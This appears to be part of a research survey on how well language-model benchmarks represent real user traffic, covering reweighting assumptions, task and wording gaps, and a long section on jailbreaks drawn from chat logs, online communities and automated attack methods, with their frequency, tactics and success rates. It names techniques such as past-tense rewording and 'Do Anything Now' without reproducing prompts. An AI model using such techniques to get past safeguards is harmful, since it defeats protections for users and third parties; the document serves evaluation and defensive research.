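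The estimate also depends on cell size. It is 100% if every message counts as its own kind and zero if all messages fall in a single cell. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the estimate to judge when further sampling will stop turning up new items. It groups texts by form rather than meaning and treats its figures as upper limits, since paraphrases count as separate items. Automated traffic, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The Blockman Go template in WildChat adds about 200,000 messages to the total but almost no one-off clusters, which makes the missing share look smaller than it is for people who type their own prompts.

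### The assumption behind a clean result

Reweighting a test result always depends on some assumption about how the test set relates to the traffic. Without one, as Kaur's extreme case of a model that fails only in some region A showed, a clean result on Q places no limit at all on the failure rate under P. Put in numbers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A clean result on prompts drawn from Q limits the failure rate under Q. With 520 prompts and no failures, that rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.
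2. If A makes up 0.1% of Q, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of missing it.
3. Nothing in the test result restricts how much of the traffic falls in A. It could be 90%, or nearly all of it, so the failure rate under P could be close to 100%.

The logic is sound, so anyone who objects has to show that something else is known about the model or the traffic, which is usually the case. For example, a developer with a traffic log may know that 90% of traffic can't fall in a region that the test barely covers. Kaur argues that the clean result supports the claim about deployment only when combined with this knowledge, so the developer should state it.

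One assumption that would repair the inference is a limit on the importance weights. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in traffic as in the test distribution, then

$$F_P=\sum_x w(x)\,Q(x)\,f(x)\le B\,F_Q.$$

If all 1,000 of the invented assistant's replies had been good, the failure rate under Q would be below 0.30% with 95% confidence. The largest weight in the tested cells is 4, so those cells would contribute at most 1.2 percentage points to the deployment failure rate. The untested health questions could add up to 15 points, for a total of 16.2%. This bound requires either that the weight limit of 4 hold for individual inputs as well as cell totals, or that the test prompts in each cell be a fair sample of that cell's traffic.

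Another requirement is that $f$ stays the same, so the model and the grader must treat a given input alike in testing and in deployment. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the results for each input don't. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) assumes this for its deployment-weighted scores, and also assumes that the test data include every profile found in deployment.

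Data alone can't show whether such an assumption holds. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that graded test results and an ungraded sample from deployment aren't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment without further assumptions. A developer with a log usually has only these two kinds of data. In one of the paper's examples, the same data imply different error rates under covariate shift and under label shift, where the mix of correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same.

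Similar prompts can fail at very different rates, so a tester can't always use test results to estimate the failure rate on similar traffic. For example, a past-tense jailbreak rewords a harmful request in the past tense, and this small change can have a large effect on the failure rate.

Some assumptions are at least partly testable. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second, simple classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original classifier on the test data and disagree with it as much as possible on ungraded deployment data. They assume that the original classifier's error rate rises no more between testing and deployment than its disagreement with the critic does. If that holds, a small rise in disagreement means the error rate can't rise much either. The resulting bound held in nearly all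 of their experiments, but these involved image classifiers, and a chatbot's failures have no obvious equivalent of the critic.

For a chatbot, the most direct fix is to draw the test prompts at random from its traffic. Q then matches P for the period sampled, every weight is 1, and any cell with much traffic will probably contain test prompts. The developer still has to assume that next month's users will make similar requests and that the model responds to replayed prompts as it does to live ones.

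## How far benchmarks lie from what users ask

Designers of well-known benchmarks usually write the prompts, take them from existing datasets or collect bug reports from software projects, rather than randomly sampling user traffic. These prompts can differ from users' messages in the task, the amount of detail given about it, and their position in an embedding space. Researchers have measured each of these differences, but only some have checked whether the difference changes a model's score.

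### The tasks users bring

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of user requests with the datasets language researchers were then using. The requests came from ShareGPT, whose users chose to upload their conversations through a browser extension. The researchers split about 51,000 conversations into 94,145 pieces, had GPT-4 name the topic and task of each, and merged the resulting 13,783 task names into broader groups. For comparison, they took 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face.

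Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the datasets, while almost all the user requests called for free-form text. About a fifth of the requests were for help with code and another fifth with writing. Six tasks that researchers had largely neglected or studied in a different form (advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation) made up 23% of requests. Planning datasets, for example, mostly involved simple actions such as arranging blocks, whereas one ShareGPT user wanted a route from London to Nice in an electric car, with charging stops and no more than five hours' driving a day.

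The comparison gives every dataset equal weight, even one that nobody uses. GPT-4 labelled the users' tasks, while the labels for the datasets came from their own metadata. "Question answering" describes a format, and a request for advice is usually a question too, so part of the gap may come from the labelling.

Later chatbot benchmarks do use open-ended requests, but the mix can still be lopsided. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, examined three of them before building their own from WildChat:

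| Benchmark | Tasks | Origin | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Existing research datasets | Over half information-seeking, 6% coding, 3% mathematics |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | Over 57% coding and debugging |
| MT-bench | 80 | Written by hand | Too few tasks for a broad test |
| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat | Sampled to resemble WildChat's categories |

More than 20 of AlpacaEval's tasks ask for recipes. Using real prompts doesn't guarantee a realistic mix. All of Arena-Hard's tasks came from a public site, yet most of them involve code, while the two classifications of WildChat described earlier put coding at 7% and 14.5%.

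Gaps also appear within a single subject. Earlier tests of models' advice on digital security and privacy used misconceptions and frequently asked questions written by experts. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that users ask by having language models classify 1.7 million English prompts from WildChat. They found 14,727 about security or privacy, just under 1%. On a hand-labelled set with a high share of such prompts, the classifier found 86% of them, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were about security or privacy.

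The researchers then read 450 of the prompts. A third were general knowledge questions, which is roughly what a list of frequently asked questions covers. Many others were requests to do something, such as draft an appeal to Google to unblock an account or a reply that would waste a scammer's time. About 10% were about the chatbot itself, and 7% were requests for help with attacks or with getting around restrictions. The sample contains 50 prompts from each of nine categories, regardless of how common each category is, so these percentages don't represent shares of traffic.

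Kim, Wu and colleagues also tested five models on 270 prompts that asked for advice. They reviewed 1,659 prompts to find those 270, so most security prompts probably ask for something else, such as code or a drafted email. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.67 out of 10 and Llama 4 averaged 6.71. But the researchers didn't run the same models on the experts' questions, so the study can't show whether the older tests were too easy, too hard or about right.

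### How much users say

Two people can ask for the same bug fix in very different ways. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks for coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands. Each task gives the agent a problem statement, which is a bug report or feature request from a public software project, then runs tests on the code it produces. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 of these problem statements with 718 requests from SWE-chat, a log of developers' sessions with coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to label the information in each statement and request.

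| | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All requests: only the problem, or the problem plus extras such as a link | 88% | 7% |
| Bug fixes: state the desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
| Bug fixes: give steps to reproduce the bug | 9% | 67% |
| Feature requests: explain the motivation | 9% | 96% |

The tone also differed, with 87% of the real requests casual and 94% of the benchmark tasks formal. Average length is a poor guide to this gap, since the real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 average for the benchmark with the shortest tasks in the comparison.

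To find out whether the gap matters, the researchers took 381 benchmark tasks, cut each task description down to what users typically provide and had GPT-5.4 reword it casually. The code and the tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times, and all seven did worse on the realistic version. The average success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, from about 47% to 40%.

A second experiment, with four of the models, measured the effects of wording and content separately. Casual rewording that kept all the information changed the success rate by an average of 0.0 points on bug fixes and −1.8 points on feature requests, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered the success rate by 8.0 points, while removing the reproduction steps, the details of the computing environment and the extras lowered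 it by only 1.8 points altogether.

The drop therefore comes mainly from missing information, not from casual language. This is a problem for embedding-based measures of coverage, because an embedding that reacts to tone would pick up the casual language, which barely mattered here, while one that captures only the topic would not detect the missing information.

Some of the drop may come from the grading. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks used, come with a list of requirements that the tests check. Kim, Gwon and colleagues merged that list into the problem statement and then shortened the combined text. A model could write a fix that a user would accept and still fail a test because it checks a requirement that the shortened text left out.

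They also kept only tasks that originally contained every kind of information or could be completed with environment details. The drop would probably be smaller across the full benchmarks, because about a quarter of the bug reports never stated the desired behaviour and so have less information to remove. Real users can also answer an agent's questions, which this test didn't allow. The seven models don't include the strongest ones available in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

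The 88% figure covers only what developers type, and agents also receive other text. The researchers started with 1,589 requests and removed 871, mostly because a model or another tool had written the text. About a third of the 1,589 were plans written by the coding agent Claude Code. These plans are still inputs to the model, so a deployment distribution for coding agents would have to include them. They are presumably more detailed than a developer's one-line complaint.

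In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied user logs for tasks in which a model calls outside tools, such as a weather service. They noticed that users bundle several simple requests into one message, rely on details from earlier turns instead of repeating them, and switch freely between tasks, follow-up questions and small talk. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Language models played both the user and the assistant, drawing on examples from the logs, and people checked every tool call.

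None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations, largely because this required succeeding four times. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of individual tasks right, and at that rate four independent tasks would all succeed about 14% of the time. The decline within conversations is better evidence of the effect of context, since the same model got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth tasks. The leading models in these results date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

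WildToolBench draws its users' habits from real logs but does not match how often each habit occurs. It has equal numbers of four kinds of task: those that need one tool call, those that need several, those where the model should ask for clarification, and ordinary chat. Every conversation also involves hidden information and changes of task, whereas real traffic almost certainly includes many simple, self-contained requests.

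### Distance in embedding space

Kaur measured how similar prompts were to each other instead of sorting them by task. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests, and from 9,089 user queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur used both embeddings and TF-IDF, an older method that represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. With either method, two benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, while a benchmark prompt and a user query averaged only about 0.056.

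Traffic is varied, so even two random user queries are unlike each other. Kaur doesn't report how similar they are on average, and without that baseline it's hard to tell whether the 0.056 means the benchmarks are remote from real use.

Suppose a log has 20 equally common topics. Two prompts on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.19, and two on different topics have 0.048. A tester copies 500 cooking questions from the log. The similarity within this test set is 0.19. A random logged prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of being about cooking, so its average similarity to a test prompt is

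$$0.05\times0.19+0.95\times0.048\approx0.055.$$

This closely matches the embedding figures, even though users wrote every prompt in the test set. Random pairs of prompts from the log also have an average similarity of 0.055, so the test prompts are as similar to the logged prompts as the logged prompts are to each other. The gap between 0.19 and 0.055 shows only that the test set is narrow, like the pharmacy tester's copied messages.

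Kaur also calculated two distances between whole sets of prompts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does include the missing baseline. Let $k$ be a measure of similarity known as a kernel, let $x$ and $x'$ be random prompts from the traffic, and let $y$ and $y'$ be random prompts from the benchmark. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)].$$

This is the similarity within the traffic plus the similarity within the benchmark, minus twice the similarity between them. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For the cooking questions, it is 0.055 + 0.19 − 0.11 = 0.135.

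The other distance, sliced Wasserstein, builds on a comparison of plain numbers. Sort two equally large lists, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, then average the differences. For the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2.5, 3.5, 20, 21, the differences are 1.5, 1.5, 17 and 17, so the distance is 9.25. Embeddings have many dimensions, so the method picks a random direction $\theta$, records how far along it each prompt lies, and calculates the distance between the two lists of positions. It repeats this for many directions and averages the results:

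$$\mathrm{SW}(P,Q)=\mathbb E_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x^{\theta}_{(i)}-y^{\theta}_{(i)}\big|\right],$$

where $x^{\theta}_{(i)}$ and $y^{\theta}_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest positions in each set. Some versions square the differences.

The distances from the benchmarks to the traffic ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, but Kaur doesn't specify which of the two measures these figures come from. Such small values don't by themselves show that the benchmarks are close to the traffic, because the scale depends on the kernel or, for sliced Wasserstein, on the number of dimensions.

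The distances between AdvBench and HarmBench ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, so the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the traffic. Kaur's conclusion that the two benchmarks together don't reveal where the traffic lies seems right. But the result also weakens the case that they are unusually far from the traffic. If the distances mainly reflected how far the benchmarks are from everyday use, two sets of harmful requests should be closer to each other than to ordinary users' queries.

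Two further baselines would help. One is the distance between random samples of the log, each about the size of a benchmark, like the baseline Seegmiller and Preum used for WildChat. The other is the distance from the log to a few hundred logged prompts on one topic. If AdvBench were no farther from the log than those prompts are, its narrow subject would be enough to explain its distance.

### Which gaps change results

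A benchmark can look different from real traffic without its scores being misleading. To find out whether they are, researchers need to compare scores on both kinds of prompt, preferably with everything else unchanged.

| Gap | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests that say less | 6.4 points lower on the same tasks | One model rose two places |
| AlpacaEval's task mix | No common scale | One pair reversed, perhaps partly because of grading |
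| Hidden information and changing requests in tool use | Lower later in conversations | Not isolated |
| Research datasets and ShareGPT requests | Not tested | Not tested |
| Experts' security questions and users' prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
| AdvBench and HarmBench in embedding space | Not tested | Not tested |

The coding result is the best controlled, though its effect on rankings is modest. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, and the other six models kept their relative order. On the realistic requests, it beat Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger that the gap between the two models shifted, by an estimated 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3). Still, Kim, Gwon and colleagues selected this pair for the test from the 21 possible pairs among the seven models.

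Lin and colleagues found a larger reversal. On AlpacaEval, a further-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 44.7%, against 34.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On WildBench, the larger model led by 60.4 to 53.9. They attribute this to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its weaker instructions to the grader. The task mix can't be the whole explanation. On WildBench, the small model roughly matched the large one on information-seeking and creative tasks and did worse overall, so giving those tasks more weight could close the gap but couldn't put the small model ten points ahead. The rest must come from the grading or from easier tasks within each category.

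A lopsided mix of tasks may also do little harm to a ranking. Arena-Hard has many coding tasks, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena visitors' ratings of the top models. WildBench's two scores reached 0.95 and 0.98. Models that are good at coding are often good at other things too, so an unrepresentative test can still put models in roughly the right order. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right order for two close competitors.

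When models score this closely, the task weights can determine which one ranks higher. The table uses Yu and colleagues' results for two models. Its last row replaces the benchmark's equal weights with an invented traffic mix of 60% single-call tasks, 25% multi-call tasks, 5% clarifications and 10% chat.

| | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Several tool calls | 40.2% | 43.8% |
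| Clarification | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Chat | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| Average with equal weights | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| Average with the invented mix | 56.2% | 57.2% |

Gemini leads by 4.5 points with equal weights and trails by one point with the invented mix. A developer choosing between the two models would need to know the real mix, which WildToolBench doesn't provide.

### Hard on purpose

Benchmark designers can fairly answer some of this criticism by saying that they never meant to sample traffic. When Lin and colleagues selected tasks from WildChat for WildBench, they removed every task that three language models all rated easy or very easy, because such tasks don't distinguish between models. They also dropped very short and very long messages, toxic conversations and those with more than five turns. WildBench therefore resembles WildChat in its categories but not in difficulty.

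Suppose 90% of a product's requests are easy and two models both get 99% of them right. On the hard 10%, one model gets 40% right and the other 60%. Across all traffic, they score 93.1% and 95.1%. With 1,000 random requests for each model, the two-point difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so a tester might miss it. With 1,000 hard requests for each, the difference is 20 points, or about nine standard errors. The hard test is better for choosing a model, but a user who saw only the winner's 60% score would badly underestimate how often it gets real requests right.

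Harder tasks help only if the model can solve some of them. Kim, Gwon and colleagues considered using tasks from DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark. But DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 suitable ones even with the full descriptions, so cutting information couldn't lower its score.

The detailed problem statements in SWE-bench are partly deliberate too. To build SWE-bench Verified, professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and discarded those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving 500. An automated test needs a clear definition of success, and a request like "this crashes, fix it" often lacks one. But this filter also removes many of the requests that most resemble what developers type. A high score therefore shows that a model can fix a well-described bug, but is weaker evidence of how it handles a vague one.

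Realistic tests can also be difficult. WildToolBench is hard mainly because its simulated users are vague and change their minds, and Yu and colleagues argue that such behaviour challenges models more than artificially complicated tasks do. In the coding study, shorter requests narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 19.8 points to 15.8, but widened the spread among four models that had been almost tied from 1.7 points to 3.3.

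Designers of harmful-request test sets may have wanted them to lie far from ordinary traffic. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents everyday use, and that an adversarial benchmark could be far from that but close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

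## Adversarial prompts from users, online communities and researchers

There is no large public collection of real attack traffic, so testers have to use substitutes to judge whether their attacks are realistic. Ordinary chat logs contain some attacks, people post others online, and researchers write many more for their own studies. None of these sources shows directly how often users attack a particular product.

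### Traffic as a mixture

It helps to treat a product's traffic as a mixture of ordinary requests, plainly harmful requests and attacks meant to get past the model's safeguards. Let $\pi_o$, $\pi_h$ and $\pi_a$ be the shares of traffic of each kind, adding up to 1. Then

$$P=\pi_oP_o+\pi_hP_h+\pi_aP_a,\qquad F_P=\pi_oF_o+\pi_hF_h+\pi_aF_a,$$

where $P_a$, for example, is the distribution of inputs among attacks and $F_a$ is the model's failure rate on them.

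Suppose a model gives bad replies to 0.1% of ordinary requests, 5% of plainly harmful ones and 30% of attacks. If 5.35% of traffic is plainly harmful and 1.75% is attacks, the overall failure rate is 0.89%, and attacks cause 59% of the failures. If attacks are instead 0.27% of traffic, the overall failure rate falls to 0.44%, and attacks cause 18% of the failures. The three failure rates are invented, but both attack shares come from real chat logs.

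The mixture also explains why a test set far from average traffic may still be close to real attacks. In a hypothetical example, prompts in red-team set A have an average similarity of 0.19 to real attacks and 0.05 to other traffic, while prompts in set B have an average similarity of 0.05 to both. With attacks at 1.75% of traffic, the average similarity to a random logged prompt is 0.052 for set A and 0.050 for set B. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with everyday queries used averages like these, which barely differ between a realistic set of attacks and an unrealistic one.

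Recall has the same problem. A set that matched every attack in the log and nothing else would have a recall of 1.75%. To judge a red-team set, a tester has to first find the attacks in the log and then compare the set with those alone.

### Harmful requests and attacks in public logs

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that users sent to the Vicuna demo in March and April 2023. An automatic tool set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. In a trial, the tool missed one of 48 toxic messages. The researchers gave jailbreaks their own label, as a special kind of toxic message.

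In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 20,000 WildChat prompts for jailbreaks. They had the open model Mistral answer each prompt, ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged. Of these, 54 were jailbreaks.

The table puts these results beside those for the larger logs. Detoxify is another automatic toxicity classifier.

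| Log | Unit | Labelled by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | User turns | Detoxify | 8.12% toxic |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% toxic |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | Either tool | 10.46% toxic |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | Both tools | 3.73% toxic |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations, including replies | OpenAI's moderation tool | 5.4% unsafe |
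| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | User turns | OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.08% toxic |
| ToxicChat | Opening messages | People, after a filter | 7.10% toxic, 1.75% jailbreaks |
| WildChat, sample from 2023 | Prompts | People, after a filter | 0.27% jailbreaks |

Each figure depends heavily on its classifier. Zhao and colleagues checked the WildChat turns that only one of the two tools had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool misses many toxic turns. One tool flagged 8.12% of turns, the other flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. If the tools' misses were independent and every flag were correct, the true share of toxic turns would be 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13.2%. This estimate is too low if the tools miss the same kinds of message, and too high if they wrongly flag many messages.

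In ToxicChat, OpenAI's tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Used alone, it would have flagged about 1% of the messages, whereas people judged 7.1% to be toxic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* also reports that the tool's recall may be low and that the log probably contains more harmful content than the 5.4% the tool flagged.

These tools also detect only toxic content, which is just part of what a model should refuse. About 89% of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged as toxic were sexual. The tools could easily miss a politely worded request for help with fraud.

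The two jailbreak figures differ by a factor of more than six, partly because Piet and colleagues could find only jailbreaks that drew a toxic answer from Mistral, while Lin, Wang and colleagues labelled attempts whether or not they worked. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for adapting safety checks to new policies, points out that merging ToxicChat's two labels into one safe-or-unsafe verdict also creates disagreements, especially when the model refused a jailbreak.

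The share of harmful requests also varies by model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* counts a jailbreak "attempt" whenever a conversation contains a flagged user message, so its attempts include plain requests for harmful content. These attempts made up 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0% with GPT-4 and 22.8% with Vicuna-33B, all on the same website. People who wanted prohibited content may have sought out a model that supplied it, or a few users may have sent large batches of requests. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that one model's mix of requests applies to another.

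The failure rate can change while the mix of prompts stays the same. According to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), newer models gave significantly fewer toxic replies even though users' jailbreak attempts remained stable.

### Jailbreaks that people post online

A community jailbreak is one that researchers collect from a forum, chat server or prompt-sharing site. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Added up by platform, their 14 sources give:

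| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks | Jailbreak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 | 40% |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 | 42% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 | 4% |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 | 9% |

The 9% depends on which sources the researchers chose, because all 225 prompts from a subreddit devoted to jailbreaking and all 79 from the website JailbreakChat count as jailbreaks. It is therefore not an estimate of $\pi_a$.

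The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36 across three Discord servers.

Most of the labels come from tags that platform users added. To check them, three people independently labelled 200 of the supposed jailbreaks and 200 of the other prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.925. This high agreement among the three people doesn't show how often they agreed with the tags.

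Piet and colleagues checked the same collection more strictly because they needed clean examples to train a jailbreak detector. They started with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks, more than the 1,405 in the original paper, so they may have used a different version or counted repeats. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts. Only about 900 of those met their definition, which required a jailbreak to work with any harmful request the user might insert.

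They had excluded 1,036 prompts, all from the website FlowGPT, because they were long role-play stories meant to draw out explicit content. Excluding them makes sense for training a detector of general-purpose jailbreaks. But most of the toxic messages in WildChat are sexual, so a tester who wants to represent real misuse might need to keep such stories.

Other collections are smaller. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used 78 jailbreaks posted on JailbreakChat up to April 27, 2023. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 448 from JailbreakChat, FlowGPT, Reddit, Discord and other sites, leaving out those with negative votes. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has 609 test prompts built from social chatbot conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum. Its prompts are a useful contrast because they come from whole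 dialogues and aren't in English.

The English-language collections overlap because they draw on the same site, JailbreakChat. It supplied all of Liu, Deng and colleagues' prompts, 79 of Shen and colleagues' and some of those in *Don't Listen To Me*. Piet and colleagues also took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of the site. Similarities between these collections are therefore weak evidence of how attackers in general write.

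### From posts to actual use

A deduplicated collection lists each posted jailbreak once, no matter how many people used it. WildChat provides rare data on how often jailbreaks are used. Many of the jailbreaks in it are exact copies of prompts circulating online, and the paper reports 9,845 occurrences of the seven most prominent. The most frequent one occurred 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now" occurred 2,337 times and came from 531 users, so which jailbreak is most common depends on whether one counts occurrences or people.

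The average success rate of jailbreaks depends on how they are weighted. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either toxicity tool flagged the reply. Across the seven jailbreaks, the average success rate is 55% if each jailbreak counts once, 52% if each use counts once, and about 44% if each jailbreak is weighted by its number of users.

Most collections have no usage counts. Piet and colleagues used votes on JailbreakChat instead, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw simulated either a novice, who favored jailbreaks with many votes, or an experienced user, who favored those whose votes were rising quickly. This produced 3,000 examples from 76 distinct jailbreaks. This model of user behavior is plausible but simple, and votes may reflect curiosity as much as use. A good test would be to compare its predictions with WildChat's counts for any jailbreaks that appear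 in both.

Posts also tend to omit the harmful request. Many community jailbreaks are templates with a gap for the user's own question, which researchers have to fill in. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 forbidden topics and combined them with 55 community jailbreaks. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered an average of 69% of the resulting prompts. This average weights all topics equally, so pornography counts as much as fraud or malware.

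In WildChat, 88.5% of toxic user turns are sexual. If the same share of the questions were instead about pornography, and the other topics split the rest equally, the average jailbreak success rate would rise to 82%, because jailbreaks worked more often on pornography. That mix may be wrong for jailbreaks in particular, but the calculation shows that realistic jailbreak text isn't enough to make a test realistic, because the requests inside it must be realistic too.

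The 69% also includes questions that the model would have answered without a jailbreak. When asked directly, it answered 41% of all the questions, including 97% of those about political lobbying. The jailbreaks made a much bigger difference for questions about illegal activity, where the share it answered rose from 5% to 52%.

Attackers who don't post their prompts are the hardest to account for. One group of similar jailbreaks began on Discord, where posters explicitly asked others not to share them on public platforms, and took 142 days to reach Reddit. A prompt that an attacker never shares appears nowhere outside the company's own logs.

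A user study in *Don't Listen To Me* suggests how closely posted jailbreaks resemble what people write for themselves. The researchers paid 92 people to try to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They used participants' ratings of their own jailbreaking knowledge to place 46 in "Expert" groups and 46 in "Novice" groups. According to the paper, 41 of the experts, or 95.3%, imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. But 41 out of 46 is 89.1%, while 95.3% is 41 out of 43, so the paper may have left three people out of the calculation.

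Novices behaved differently, and 39 of the 46 began by asking for the story directly, which failed every time. When they did disguise the request, their prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because they knew fewer existing examples. A collection of posted jailbreaks may therefore represent experienced hobbyists fairly well but miss much of what beginners try. The participants were volunteers who received a gift card and worked toward one assigned goal, so the study can't show how common either group is among attackers.

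### Attacks that researchers make

Researcher-made attacks are easy to produce in bulk, but they can be repetitive or unlike anything a user would type. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares several automated attack methods on the open model Vicuna. AutoDAN's successful attacks had an average similarity to one another of 0.97, where 1 means identical, while PAIR's averaged 0.53. A third method, GCG, often produces gibberish. Its attacks had a perplexity of over 4,000, compared with about 9 for PAIR's, so they would be easy to distinguish from human writing.

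The paper's main contribution is a way to learn from real users. Its researchers took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training, leaving about 16,850. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, and the researchers grouped tactics with similar definitions. They did the same for community jailbreaks and for the output of three automated methods:

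| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.93 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M users | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.49 |
| *Do Anything Now* | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |

The logs' lead in distinct tactics is partly due to their size, since a larger sample almost always turns up more. Comparing community jailbreaks with PAIR is more informative, because there are 1.7 times as many community prompts but they contain 3.1 times as many distinct tactics. The community prompts also combine more tactics per prompt, which doesn't depend on sample size in the same way. So the community jailbreaks seem more varied than PAIR's automated attacks.

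The filtering makes the user prompts an imperfect sample of attacks. It removed attacks that failed even on a weakly defended model, and it could keep a plain harmful request if that model answered it. The number of prompts that passed the filter, about 16,850, is therefore not a count of jailbreaks in the two logs.

The same counts suggest that the two groups of users share roughly 741 tactics, which is 29% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 19% of those in WildChat. The separate counts for the two logs add up to 6,429 distinct tactics, but the combined logs contain only 5,688. The overlap could well be larger, because GPT-4 may have described one tactic in two ways that the grouping failed to match. Still, anyone who treats one log's attacks as representative will probably miss some of the attacks in the other.

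Some researcher attacks are also built from user attacks. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, and WildTeaming used tactics mined from sources including WildChat to generate WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples. A tester could find that WildJailbreak's attacks resemble WildChat simply because they were partly derived from it.

### What counts as a successful attack

Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. In WildChat, a reply counted as a success only if a toxicity tool flagged it, so only 16% of the replies to "Do Anything Now" qualified. Shen and colleagues instead asked whether the model had answered the question. In their tests, jailbreaks of the "Do Anything Now" type produced hardly any toxic language, while another type produced it in over 22% of replies. A calm, detailed answer about how to commit fraud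 is a success by their definition, but a toxicity tool would probably miss it.

A jailbreak can also produce an answer that is useless to the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing graders significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgments. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. The paper's grader scores whether the model refused and how convincing and specific the answer is. It can still be lenient, because its instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, tell it to give the higher score when in doubt.

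*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six jailbreak graders with human labels on two datasets. JADES agreed best with the human labels overall, and the StrongREJECT and HarmBench graders were also consistently strong. The others did noticeably worse, particularly on ambiguous replies where the model hadn't refused.

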